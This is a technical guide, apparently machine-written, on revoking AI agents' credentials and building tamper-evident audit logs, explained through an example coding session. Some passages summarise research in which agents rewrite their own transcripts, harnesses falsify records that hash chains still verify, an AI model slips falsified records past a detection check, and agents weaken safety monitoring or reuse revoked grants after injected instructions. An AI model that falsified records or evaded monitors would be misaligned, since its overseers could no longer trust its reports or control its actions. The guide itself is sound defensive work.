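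A program can make thousands of calls in a window that seems short to a person. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates that a 60-second window allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls, or 100 a second. At that rate, the introspection case above allows 6,500 calls and the self-contained token 120,000. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, suggests limiting a credential to a number of operations as well as a time. If Ana's agent is limited to 200 requests, a late revocation can expose her to at most 200 unauthorised ones. Enforcing the limit requires a count, which is easy for a single broker to keep but hard for several servers that check a self-contained token independently.

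The formula covers only new requests. If the agent queued a build at 10:09, the hosting service checked the token when it accepted the build and may not check it again when the build runs, which could be at 10:11 or at midnight. Work that a service has already accepted can take effect at any time after revocation unless a fence checks it again just before it does.

### Pushing revocations to services

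Checking each token with its issuer adds work to every request. The issuer can instead send out a message when it revokes something, and the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardises such messages. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware. The component that guards the keys subscribes to these messages and destroys the keys when a company revokes the agent's session at its identity provider.

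Delivery of the message doesn't prove that the revocation has taken effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, separate six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a message.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway that guards a tool starts to refuse the revoked authority.
6. No further effect occurs during a stated period of observation.

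They tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. In the faulty condition, they cut only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, so everything looked normal to the issuer. Its gateways still let through all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 in total, and each call changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in all 30 rounds on a second set of machines.

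Liu and colleagues assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the disconnected gateways, so that proportion does not estimate how often revocation fails. The experiment shows that the issuer cannot see the failure. They also prove the general result that a monitor that sees only the first four stages gets the same evidence whether every gateway has complied or one has not.

The result was the same with a live agent. When delivery worked, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after revocation. When the link was cut, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 effects.

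For Ana, the revocation service should report success only when it has a receipt from every place that accepts the token. If one of them is unreachable, the revocation could take arbitrarily long to get there, and only the token's expiry time limits the exposure, so a long-lived token is riskier than it looks even with a good revocation system.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Another approach is to make a credential stop working unless a regular signal confirms that it is still valid. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes this for agents that start many sub-agents. Every 10 seconds, the parent agent signs a short statement of the current time period, called a heartbeat. To use a service, a sub-agent has to sign a fresh challenge with its own key and attach a recent heartbeat. The service checks both signatures and the heartbeat's age. It needs only the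 parent's public key and a clock, so it can do this without contacting a central server.

If the heartbeats stop, the longest time for which a sub-agent can keep working is:

window ≤ accepted age of a heartbeat + heartbeat interval + clock error

Deochake gives a worst-case revocation time of 40 seconds for a 10-second heartbeat interval. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the heartbeats cut off all the descendants within the calculated limit. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which matches the ratio of an unrevoked token's one-hour lifetime to 40 seconds. Ana's 65 seconds with introspection is much closer to 40. The main advantage over introspection is that the limit holds even when the network is down.

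A trusted service outside the session should hold the key that signs heartbeats. If Ana's agent signed them for its own sub-agents, it could keep those sub-agents running for as long as it ran. Anyone who steals the key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the only remedy is to tell every service to stop accepting the key, which again requires a network. Deochake assumes that secure hardware protects the key.

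### Intermediaries and epoch numbers

The owner of an object can revoke a capability, in Hardy's sense, even after the holder has passed the handle on, using a method David Redell proposed in 1974. The handle the owner gives out refers to an intermediary, which forwards requests to the real object. To revoke access, the owner disables the intermediary, which immediately stops every copy of the handle from working. Ana's credential broker is an intermediary of this kind.

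An epoch number allows revocation without a separate forwarder. Each grant carries a number, and the service that controls the resource stores the lowest number it accepts. Raising that minimum invalidates all older grants, including ones that nobody has listed. This is useful when an agent may have delegated widely, but it revokes every grant that shares the number. Ana's session therefore needs its own number, or revoking it would also stop her colleagues' agents.

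PORTICO, which Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes in *Lingering Authority*, combines both ideas inside a coding session. It addresses authority that an agent needed for part of a task and still has afterwards. In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into a second one:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It asks for access to the second file. A contract written before the task permits this, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing that file. Each handle works only for that file, that operation and that grant's epoch.
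3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, which closes the grant. PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's list of tools and rejects any later attempt to use them.

Only a trusted event can close or reopen a grant. PORTICO launches the tests itself and ignores the model's statement that the subtask is complete.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a second system that granted the same permissions as PORTICO at the same turns but never withdrew them. Both systems completed 10 of 10 runs without leaving the task's scope. When the agent tried to reread a file after the grant had closed, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs and the second system allowed it in all 10.

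A test this small shows that the mechanism works and that revocation accounts for the result. It doesn't measure how reliable PORTICO is or how often agents misuse leftover authority in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples, and even ten independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. The other system's result was certain in advance because it had no code to withdraw a grant.

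A second experiment tested harmful effects instead of rereading. In six cases, a model used a handle once and then received an injected instruction to use it again after closure to write a file, alter a Git repository or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while the system without revocation carried them out.

In additional runs on real Python projects, revocation also reduced the number of tasks agents finished, from 42 of 42 when grants stayed open to 31 of 42 under PORTICO. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask for a new one. Ana would notice these failures, and she can fix a contract that closes too early.

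PORTICO handles one request at a time. In a system that runs several at once, a call could pass the check just before the grant closes and take effect just after, so the system needs a fence. Santos-Grueiro says that it must either process the closure in order with the calls or check the handle again immediately before a call takes effect.

### Three successful stops and a late effect

Suppose that at 10:09 Ana's agent asks a deployment service to release a new version of billing, and the service queues the job. (The company currently allows this through a rule that deploys accepted changes.) At 10:10, the agent framework correctly reports that it has cancelled the run, the authorisation server correctly reports that it has revoked the token, and the agent's process exits. At 10:15, a worker at the deployment service takes the job from the queue and releases the new version using the worker's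 own credential.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a counterexample of this form to argue for a stricter goal, which it calls root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original source of authority, such as Ana's grant to session 71. The root is quiescent when no new effect can depend on it and the responsible services have accounted for everything they accepted under it. Other work may continue, and past effects remain.

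The protocol starts with a *cut*, in which a trusted ledger permanently retires the root's epoch number. After that, nobody can issue or delegate authority under that number. Existing jobs still carry it, so the cut alone doesn't stop the deployment.

Each service that can cause an effect then installs a fence that rejects any attempt under the old number. A job may have got through between the cut and the fence, so the service must also give a signed receipt for every job it accepted before installing its fence. Each service orders these events by its own log, so there is no need to compare clocks.

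Messages between services need to be tracked separately, because one can still be in transit when the agent's machine has nothing left to send and the deployment service has nothing waiting. The protocol gives each handover a unique identifier and requires proof that the receiver accepted the message, rejected it or let it expire.

A verifier combines this evidence into one of three answers:

- *Quiescent*: every service has installed its fence, and the evidence accounts for all the work and all the messages.
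- *Not quiescent*: the evidence identifies something that can still act, or an effect that got past a fence.
- *Indeterminate*: evidence is missing or contradictory.

Waiting longer never changes "indeterminate" into "quiescent". An operator who sees it has to find the missing evidence or isolate the service.

Zhu and Wang built a small version with a ledger and a simulated service on one machine, and tested it on 17 cases, which all came out as they had specified. The most informative cases used the same late effect with different controls. The effect went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. The service rejected it in the two cases with a cut and a fence, and again after a restart and when a process tried to use an old copy of the ledger. A separately written checker gave the same result in all 17 cases and rejected all 44 records that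 Zhu and Wang had altered to hide a violation.

These tests are good evidence that the fence is what stops late work, but they involved no outside service, and the effects were harmless log entries. Zhu and Wang also didn't test token revocation or process exit as controls. The case against relying on those comes from the counterexample and their formal argument, which seems sound because neither action affects a job that another company has already accepted.

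If the deployment service can't list its accepted jobs, can't install a fence and offers no guaranteed expiry, no protocol can determine from outside whether a job is still waiting. The correct answer is then "indeterminate", however long Ana waits. She can avoid this in future sessions by not giving agents access to such a service, or by sending every request through a gateway that holds each job until it is due to run and checks it before releasing it.

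A positive answer also requires a complete list of services, correct software at each one and a trustworthy ledger, all of which join the TCB. Ana's session can exit only through the proxy, so fences at the proxy and on builds at the hosting service would provide most of the full protocol's benefit. A company whose agents delegate to many outside services has more reason to want the full protocol.

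### Work that another grant supports

Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben both delegate test runs to a shared agent, which starts two workers. If Ana revokes her delegation, many systems would revoke everything downstream of it, including the shared agent and its workers. Ben's tests would then stop, even though nobody had revoked his delegation.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority. They treat delegation as a graph G, with an arrow for each grant, and call an agent reachable if a chain of valid grants connects it to a trusted root. If somebody withdraws one grant, e, the agents to revoke are

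reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

which means those that were reachable before and aren't reachable now. The shared agent and its workers are still reachable through Ben, so the set is empty. Had Ben never delegated to the shared agent, the set would contain all three.

In tests on records of LangGraph workflows, VERA's rule kept the agent running in all 320 withdrawals that involved an agent with a second grant. The simpler rule of revoking everything downstream stopped the agent every time. Another simpler rule, which revokes only within one organisation, left some agents active in all 880 cases where revocation should have extended into another organisation.

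When several grants are withdrawn at once, the system has to remove them all before working out which agents are still reachable. If Ana and Ben both withdraw at 10:10 and the system considers each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other grant still supports their shared agent, so the agent keeps running with no support. Liu and colleagues sampled about 40,000 combined withdrawals in random graphs, and considering the grants separately missed at least one unsupported agent in roughly 21% of those withdrawals.

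The rule assumes that either grant is enough on its own. If company policy required both Ana's and Ben's approval, the shared agent should stop when one of them withdraws. The calculation also has to treat each permission separately, because Ben's grant to run tests doesn't support the agent's access to a repository that only Ana opened to it. The workflows were real software, but Liu and colleagues designed the tasks, so the results don't show how often companies will face these situations.

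Keeping the shared agent alive also risks letting it finish Ana's job with Ben's authority. Zhu and Wang's protocol allows a job to continue only if a new authorisation decision, based entirely on current grants, covers exactly the same remaining work, so relabelling Ana's job as Ben's isn't enough.

A revocation service therefore has to store who granted what to whom. A list of current permissions is not enough, as *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) shows with two cases that look identical before a revocation. In both, a second agent may export some data. In the first case, its permission comes only through a first agent, while in the second the company has also granted it directly. When the company revokes the first agent's grant, the export must stop in the first case but may continue in the second. Agents can't be relied on to keep track of this. *ResidualAuth* tested four language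 models on short summaries of the history, and none got more than 2 of 16 such pairs right.

The record must also survive restoration from a backup. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that can copy themselves, replace themselves or roll back to an earlier version by modifying their own software. A copy that was offline during a revocation can later present a saved grant, and an old version can return with an identity that has since been revoked. Under the paper's rules, a restored agent counts as new and needs new authorisation. The same danger applies to the revocation service. If an administrator restores its database from a copy made at 10:05, Ana's revocation at 10:10 disappears unless the services that received it refuse to go back to an earlier state.

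### When a service can't check the status

Suppose the hosting service can't reach the authorisation server for introspection. It has a cached reply from a minute ago showing that Ana's token was active. It can refuse her agent's next request or accept it based on the cached reply.

The 65-second window in Ana's case assumes that the hosting service refuses the token once the cached reply is 60 seconds old. If the service keeps accepting it, the window becomes 20 minutes again. A thief with a copy of the token would then have a reason to block the authorisation server, since that would keep the token working until 10:30. A launcher that drops a restriction when a service is down has the same weakness.

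Refusing does more harm here than at launch because the agent may be halfway through a task. If it has made one of two changes that depend on each other, refusing the second may leave the repository broken. A ten-minute outage also interrupts every running session, which means about ten at once if the company's 200 daily sessions last half an hour each and are spread across a ten-hour day. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the company can do so by causing an outage.

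One compromise is to set the maximum age of a status reply according to the risk. Blackburn and colleagues do this for each piece of evidence that supports a transaction. For Ana's agent, a five-minute-old reply might be enough for reading billing and a 60-second-old one for writing to it, while starting a deployment would require a live reply. During a short outage, the agent could still read code and run tests, so it would lose very little.

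Grace periods in the heartbeat design work the same way. Deochake's design refuses by default when no recent heartbeat has arrived, but an optional grace period lets it tolerate short interruptions. A 60-second grace period prevents some false refusals but also lets a revoked sub-agent keep operating for up to 60 more seconds.

Refusal is the better default for actions that Ana can't reverse. Continuing on cached status is reasonable for reading and for changes that wait for a person's approval, as long as the status has an age limit that is fixed in advance and that the agent can't extend. If an interruption would do harm, the company should arrange the work so that it can stop safely between steps, because the network will eventually fail even without an attacker.

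### If an attacker controls the revocation service

At the very least, an attacker could revoke credentials that people still need. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that revokes all of one user's tokens and makes the user log in again. This is useful when someone has stolen the user's laptop, but anyone who can send the request for every employee can stop the whole company's work.

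The attacker could also ignore Ana's request to revoke a token and tell her that the revocation had worked. Her agent would then keep its two rights until 10:30. The token's expiry time limits this damage only if the revocation service can't extend it.

Some designs give the revocation service much more power than revocation needs. Under RFC 7009, the client sends the token to the server, so an attacker who controls the server can use a bearer token instead of revoking it. Introspection sends the server every active token in the same way. Because the reply can list the token's rights, the attacker could also make a hosting service accept Ana's token for all 40 repositories. An attacker who controls the heartbeat key can keep alive any sub-agent that depends on it. If the revocation service is also the credential broker, the attacker can act with every token the broker holds.

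A safer revocation service can only take authority away. It refers to a token by its session number and never receives the token. It can raise an epoch number, but the services that enforce the number refuse to lower it. It has no part in issuing tokens or deciding what they cover. An attacker who takes over the revocation service can interrupt sessions or let one run until it expires, but can't give Ana's agent a third right.

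A compromised service can report a revocation that never happened, so somebody has to check its reports against another source. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* suggests comparing the time the company disabled the agent's identity with the time anything last acted under it. The second time should come from the hosting service's own records. If it is later than the first by more than the expected exposure window, either the revocation failed or some of the agent's earlier work is still running.

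## Keeping an audit record the agent cannot alter

Comparing the time of a revocation with the time of the agent's last act is useful only if the agent couldn't have changed either record.

An audit record is an entry that a trusted component makes at the time of an event, so that somebody who wasn't there can later establish what happened and on whose authority. A session produces other material that looks similar:

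- The agent's transcript contains the prompts, the model's output and the results of tool calls. The harness writes it, and reads it back to continue the conversation.
- Debugging logs help developers find faults. Developers often shorten them or turn them off, and nobody promises that they are complete.
- Live monitoring examines events as they happen and may pause the session. A monitor can read audit records as they arrive, but if it misses something at 10:09, only a stored record will help anyone at 11:00.

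The transcript is worth keeping because it is the only place where the model's stated reasons appear. But Li and colleagues found that agents can often rewrite their own transcripts, so the transcript can't serve as the audit record.

### Separating the recorder from the recorded

For an audit log to be sound, the component that writes a record must not be the party whose acts it records, and the agent must have no authority over the records' storage.

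An agent also has authority over the audit record if it can kill the audit service, fill its disk or change its settings, because it can then prevent a record without touching the log. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, part of a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, therefore covers the logging tools and settings as well as the records. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

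Agent frameworks rarely separate the software that runs the agent from the software that writes its audit record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen had no such record. The other three kept an append-only log, but the agent's own runtime wrote it.

For Ana's session, the audit service should run under its own user ID, outside the session's namespaces and preferably on another machine. The launcher, the proxy and the other trusted services send it records over connections that let them add entries but not read or change them. The audit service itself adds the time, a sequence number and the writer's identity to each entry. The launcher has to close its connection before the harness starts, as with the token issuer's socket, or the agent could add entries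 in the launcher's name.

### What to record

Ana's session might leave these records, all marked with session number 71:

| No. | Time | Written by | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | Launcher | Request from user ID 1000 (Ana) for a coding agent on billing; hash of the harness |
| 2 | 10:00:00 | Launcher | Derived authority: read and write on billing until 10:30, with the versions of the rights and policies behind it |
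| 3 | 10:00:01 | Launcher | Configuration: user ID 1500, list of mounts, one socket to the proxy, token T-88 |
| 4 | 10:00:02 | Launcher | Checks: Ana's home directory unreachable, hosting service reachable, T-88 reaches only billing |
| 5 | 10:00:03 | Termination service | Privilege dropped: the kernel lists no root ID and no capabilities for the child or the launcher |
| 6 | 10:09:10 | Proxy | About to use T-88 to send change 4f2a to billing |
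| 7 | 10:09:11 | Proxy | Hosting service accepted change 4f2a |
| 8 | 10:12:00 | Termination service | Ana ordered a stop; the proxy now refuses new requests |
| 9 | 10:12:04 | Termination service | All local processes have ended |
| 10 | 10:12:05 | Revocation service | T-88 cancelled; hosting service confirmed |
| 11 | 10:12:06 | Termination service | Session closed; one queued build still unresolved |

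The termination service writes record 5 because the launcher's own statement that it gave up its privilege would be weak evidence. The launcher sends the child its "go" message only after the audit service confirms that record, so a session that can't be recorded never starts.

The log should also record failed launches and refused requests. If the proxy refuses forty attempts to reach shared-lib, those refusals may be the only sign that the agent was trying to get around its restrictions.

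The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft internet standard for agents, lists minimum contents for each record, including the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related events. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. For Ana, "sent a change to billing" is too vague. Record 6 identifies the change, so an auditor can find exactly which code the agent sent.

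No component should take permissions from the log. Otherwise, anyone who inserted a false record could give the agent new rights. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, makes it a principle that records describe authority and never create it.

### Hash chains

Keeping the agent away from the log doesn't stop an administrator, or an attacker who has taken over the audit service, from editing it. A log is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect later changes and deletions. The simplest way to achieve this is a hash chain, in which the hash for each record also covers the hash before it. With H as the hash function:

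h1 = H(record 1)
h2 = H(h1, record 2)
h3 = H(h2, record 3)

and so on, up to h11. Suppose somebody edits record 6 to name a different change. Its hash no longer matches h6. The editor can replace h6, but then h7 is wrong, and after that h8, until the last hash in the log has changed too. An auditor who already knows the true h11 will notice.

If the auditor gets h11 from the same store as the records, the editor can recompute the whole chain. The editor can also delete records from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. If somebody deleted records 8 to 11, the log would look like that of a session that nobody had stopped. The auditor therefore needs to get both the latest hash and the number of records from outside that store.

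### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a hash chain means working through every later one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, reduce this work with a version of the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For eight records it works like this:

1. Hash each record separately, giving h1 to h8.
2. Hash these in pairs. For example, h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4).
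3. Hash the pairs in pairs, giving h1234 and h5678.
4. Hash those two together. The result is the root, a single hash that depends on all eight records.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the audit service sends the record with h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, record 3 is in the log, unchanged and in the third position.

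A proof for a log of eight records needs three hashes because 8 is 2^3, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,000,000 records needs 20, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes 640 bytes plus the record itself. In Crosby and Wallach's own comparison, a hash chain for a log of 80 million events might need 800 megabytes to prove what their prototype proved in 3 kilobytes.

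A log also has to be consistent over time. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had only four records, which was h1234. The log now has eight. The audit service sends h5678, and the auditor combines the saved h1234 with it. If the result is today's root, nobody has altered the first four records in between. (Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes.)

These proofs can't expose a log operator who keeps two histories and shows each to a different auditor, because each history is consistent on its own. To catch this, auditors have to compare the roots they have received, or the operator has to publish each root where everyone sees it. Auditors also have to check the records, since Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will audit a record can safely change it. The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates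 that identify websites. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same design to agents' actions.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009. If each of the company's 200 daily sessions produced 500 records, the audit service would receive 100,000 a day, or about three a second over a ten-hour day.

A hash chain is enough for Ana's session alone, since an auditor can read all of it. The tree is useful when an outsider has to check one record without seeing records from other sessions.

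### Forward-secure logging and the outside copy

An auditor's copy of the root protects only the records that existed when the auditor received it. Whoever takes over the audit service can still rewrite everything since then. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, address this for a machine that contacts a trusted one only occasionally:

1. Before the first record, the two machines agree on a secret key.
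2. For each record, the logging machine extends a hash chain and uses the current key to compute a short code over the chain's new value. Only somebody with that key can produce the code.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key.
4. At the end, it writes a closing record and erases the last key.

An attacker who takes over after record 50 finds only the key for record 51. Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards to get the earlier keys, so the attacker can't forge replacements for records 1 to 50. This property is called forward security. The trusted machine kept the first key and can compute all the others to check the log. The protection has a small gap, because an attacker who arrives after the logging machine has written a record but before it has erased the key can still change that record.

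Schneier and Kelsey point out that no such scheme can protect records written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Such a scheme can reveal that records were deleted but can't prevent the deletion. It is unnecessary if the logging machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because each record can be sent there immediately.

Ana's audit service has such a connection most of the time. If it sends out only the latest root every ten seconds, an attacker can rewrite at most the records from the ten seconds before the takeover. Forward security reduces that to about one record. Without forward security, the exposed period would grow during a network outage, so the service should use both methods.

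The outside copy must also be beyond the control of whoever runs the log. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log inside the operator's own trust domain may show tampering, but people relying on it must still trust the operator. If one administrator at Ana's company controls both the log and the only copy of its root, that administrator can replace both. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing the evidence from agent runs, adds a signed timestamp from a trusted service. The timestamp makes it hard to invent an old record later, but the company could still discard a record it regrets. A customer or an outside auditor should therefore also receive each root.

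### Does a tamper-evident log show what the agent did?

A company might point to such a log and say that it shows what the agent did. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Nobody has altered the records since they entered the log.
2. Every act of the agent has a record.
3. Each record was true when its author wrote it.
4. The records reveal what each act was for.

The cryptography supports only the premise about alteration, and only if an outsider holds the latest root and somebody checks the log against it.

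Verifying a log can't establish that it records every act. Zhao gives a constructed example in which an agent's signed and chained log verifies perfectly and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. Zhao also proves the general point. If two histories differ only in one forbidden act, which the agent's side left out of its log, the log is the same in both, so no method that reads only that log can tell them apart. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as something it doesn't attempt.

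Records can go missing without anyone meaning to hide them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, calls were missing from the saved records for this or a similar reason, with no indication that anything had been left out.

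A false record can be as well protected as a true one. Dai and colleagues gave another harness, aider, a hash chain over its own records and then made it falsify them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it recorded a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three AI models whether somebody had changed them. Two of the models flagged 49% of the altered records. The third flagged 85%, but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records.

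The successful method used a second record made outside the harness. A logging proxy stored everything that passed between the harness and the model, while another component stored the processes started and the files changed. A program then compared this record with the harness's own, treating anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or a change. The comparison caught all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the rules fixed before the runs began, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or changed text on 84 unaltered records.

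Both outside records mattered. In one experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it. The model traffic therefore contained the false result, and the change could be detected only from the test process's exit code, which a separate component had stored. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to hide. Ana's proxy already carries the model traffic, so it can store that record, and a component outside the session can store the exit codes.

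These are strong results for runs of at most seven minutes on five harnesses. However, an AI model that knew the rules got all 35 of its attempts past the check by repeating a genuine sentence from the record. After a one-line repair, all 50 of its attempts in the next round failed.

The second writer must also be trustworthy. If an attacker controls Ana's proxy, the outside record will be the false one. Dai and colleagues checked their proxy's records against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched. The hosting service's history can provide the same check for changes to billing.

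Even a complete and accurate log doesn't establish why an agent acted. Records 6 and 7 show that the agent sent change 4f2a, which it was permitted to do, but not whether it was fixing the test, had made a mistake or was following a stranger's instructions. The transcript may contain an explanation, but the model wrote it. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among the gaps that no current technology closes.

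Records of people's approvals have the same limit, since they can show that Ana's account approved an action but not that she understood it. A confirmation given in the harness's own window is even weaker evidence, because the harness writes that record. Under the IETF draft, such a confirmation counts as authorisation only if it is tied to a grant from the authorisation server.

### Claims that records can settle

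Zhao proposes deciding what a claim means before looking at any records. This requires specifying the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Unlike "Our agent is safe", the claim "Session 71 changed no repository other than billing between 10:00 and 10:30, according to the hosting service's history" can be checked.

One authenticated change to shared-lib is enough to refute the claim, but to support it the auditor needs the whole history for those 30 minutes and some assurance that no change could bypass it. If the hosting service has lost ten minutes of that history, the verdict is "undecidable", unless the surviving part already contains a violation. Tong and colleagues apply a similar rule, never counting missing evidence as proof that nothing happened. Record 11 follows this rule by listing the queued build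 as unresolved.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. According to Zhao, the requirement applies from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

### When logging fails

Suppose the audit service's disk fills up at 10:08, a minute before the agent tries to send its change. NIST's control for this case, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an alert and lets the organisation decide what else to do. Its examples are overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and ceasing to generate records.

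If the system overwrites old records when the disk is full, an agent can erase its own history by making many requests. If the disk holds 100,000 records and each request produces two, an agent that makes 100 requests a second replaces everything in a little over eight minutes. Continuing without records is worse, because an agent can then fill the disk to gain unrecorded access. Shutting everything down prevents both but lets one agent stop all the other agents' sessions, so each session needs its own limit on log space.

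Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* describes a stricter version of the control, which allows a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation unless another way of logging is available. The reduced mode suits Ana's session. The proxy writes a record before it forwards a request, and refuses the request if the audit service doesn't confirm the record. The agent can still read code and run tests, but it can't change anything outside the session. A small reserve of storage, protected by forward security, lets the session work normally through a short outage.

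Stop orders and revocations need the opposite rule. The termination service should act first, keep a local record, and send it to the audit service when that service is available. If it waited for the audit service before acting, anyone who disabled the audit service could make a session impossible to stop.

The proxy writes a record before each request, so if it crashes between records 6 and 7, the log shows that it was about to send a change but not whether the change arrived. The auditor then has to check with the hosting service.

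### Secrets and personal data

An audit log collects sensitive material in one place, keeps it for years and exists to be read by other people. If the proxy recorded whole requests, every entry would contain a working token. The IETF draft repeats earlier advice to log a token's identifier or hash instead. Hashing hides a long random token well but not an email address, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

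Personal data is harder to avoid. The outside account that exposed the false records consists largely of model traffic, which for Ana includes billing's source code and any customer details in its test files. Collecting better evidence about the agent therefore means keeping more of other people's data. The company can encrypt this traffic, store it separately for a shorter time, and put only its hash in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of events by default and can disclose them one at a time. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the key for each record depends partly on its type, so a reviewer can get keys that open only the stop orders.

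Someone will eventually have a good reason to delete logged data, but removing a record breaks a hash chain. If the log holds only a hash of the contents, the company can delete the contents, which are stored separately, or destroy the key to them, and the chain still verifies. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) recommends keeping evidence of the deletion. That evidence matters because an attacker could use the same procedure to destroy the contents of record 6. Each deletion should require an authorised request that has its own record, and the agent must have no way to make such a request.

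## Listing and reviewing every trusted component

Ana's launcher now has a proxy, a termination service, a revocation service and an audit service around it. Someone who favours a narrow launcher can still argue that her trusted computing base is small:

1. The launcher sets every limit on the agent before the agent runs.
2. If those limits are right, the session has the security properties that Ana wants.
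3. The launcher is short enough for one person to review completely.
4. So Ana's security rests on a small amount of code that somebody has checked.

A small trusted base is worth having. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary trusted code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. A small trusted core is also feasible. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's proposed action at each stage before it takes effect. The prototype's trusted core has about 1,500 lines.

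Correct limits don't guarantee a secure session, because the launcher only sets them. The kernel enforces the file limits, the proxy enforces the network limits, and the hosting service enforces the limits in the token. If any of these fails, the session isn't secure, even if the launcher set every limit correctly.

The launcher also works from inputs it can't check, such as the identity provider's statement that a login is Ana's and the policy files that administrators write. A small mistake in a policy can do great harm. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a gateway that stops agents from combining permitted actions into a forbidden result, using a list of forbidden pairs such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. With the full list, none of 544 data-stealing attacks succeeded. After Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% succeeded, although the gateway's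 code was the same.

Reviewing source code also leaves a gap, because the machine runs what the build pipeline made from that code, and a compromised compiler or package can add code that no reviewer saw.

Finally, reviewers looking for lasting privilege will find it in the termination service rather than the launcher. The launcher is root for about three seconds, while the termination service is root for the full 30 minutes, and a hostile agent may be running the whole time.

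### Do separate components fail separately?

Defenders of the narrow launcher can accept all of this and reply that what matters is how the trusted code is divided, not how much of it there is. If the components are separate programs with narrow interfaces, a fault in one does limited damage, and reviewers can examine them one at a time.

Separating components can make confinement less likely to break. As an invented example, suppose six components each have a 2% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If they form one program in which any such flaw breaks confinement, the chance of that happening is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. If they are separated so that confinement depends on only two of them, the chance is about 4%.

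Real designs limit damage in this way. Tong and colleagues report that in AID-Guard, someone who steals the key that signs confirmations can fake a user's presence but can't forge the user's original approval. Zheng and Yang distinguish keys that grant authority from keys used by intermediate stages. A thief with a granting key can authorise almost anything, whereas a thief with a stage key can sign false output for that stage, which later checks may still reject. Unmitigated Risk describes a certificate service split into compartments, in which the part that issues certificates repeats the checks that another part has reported as complete.

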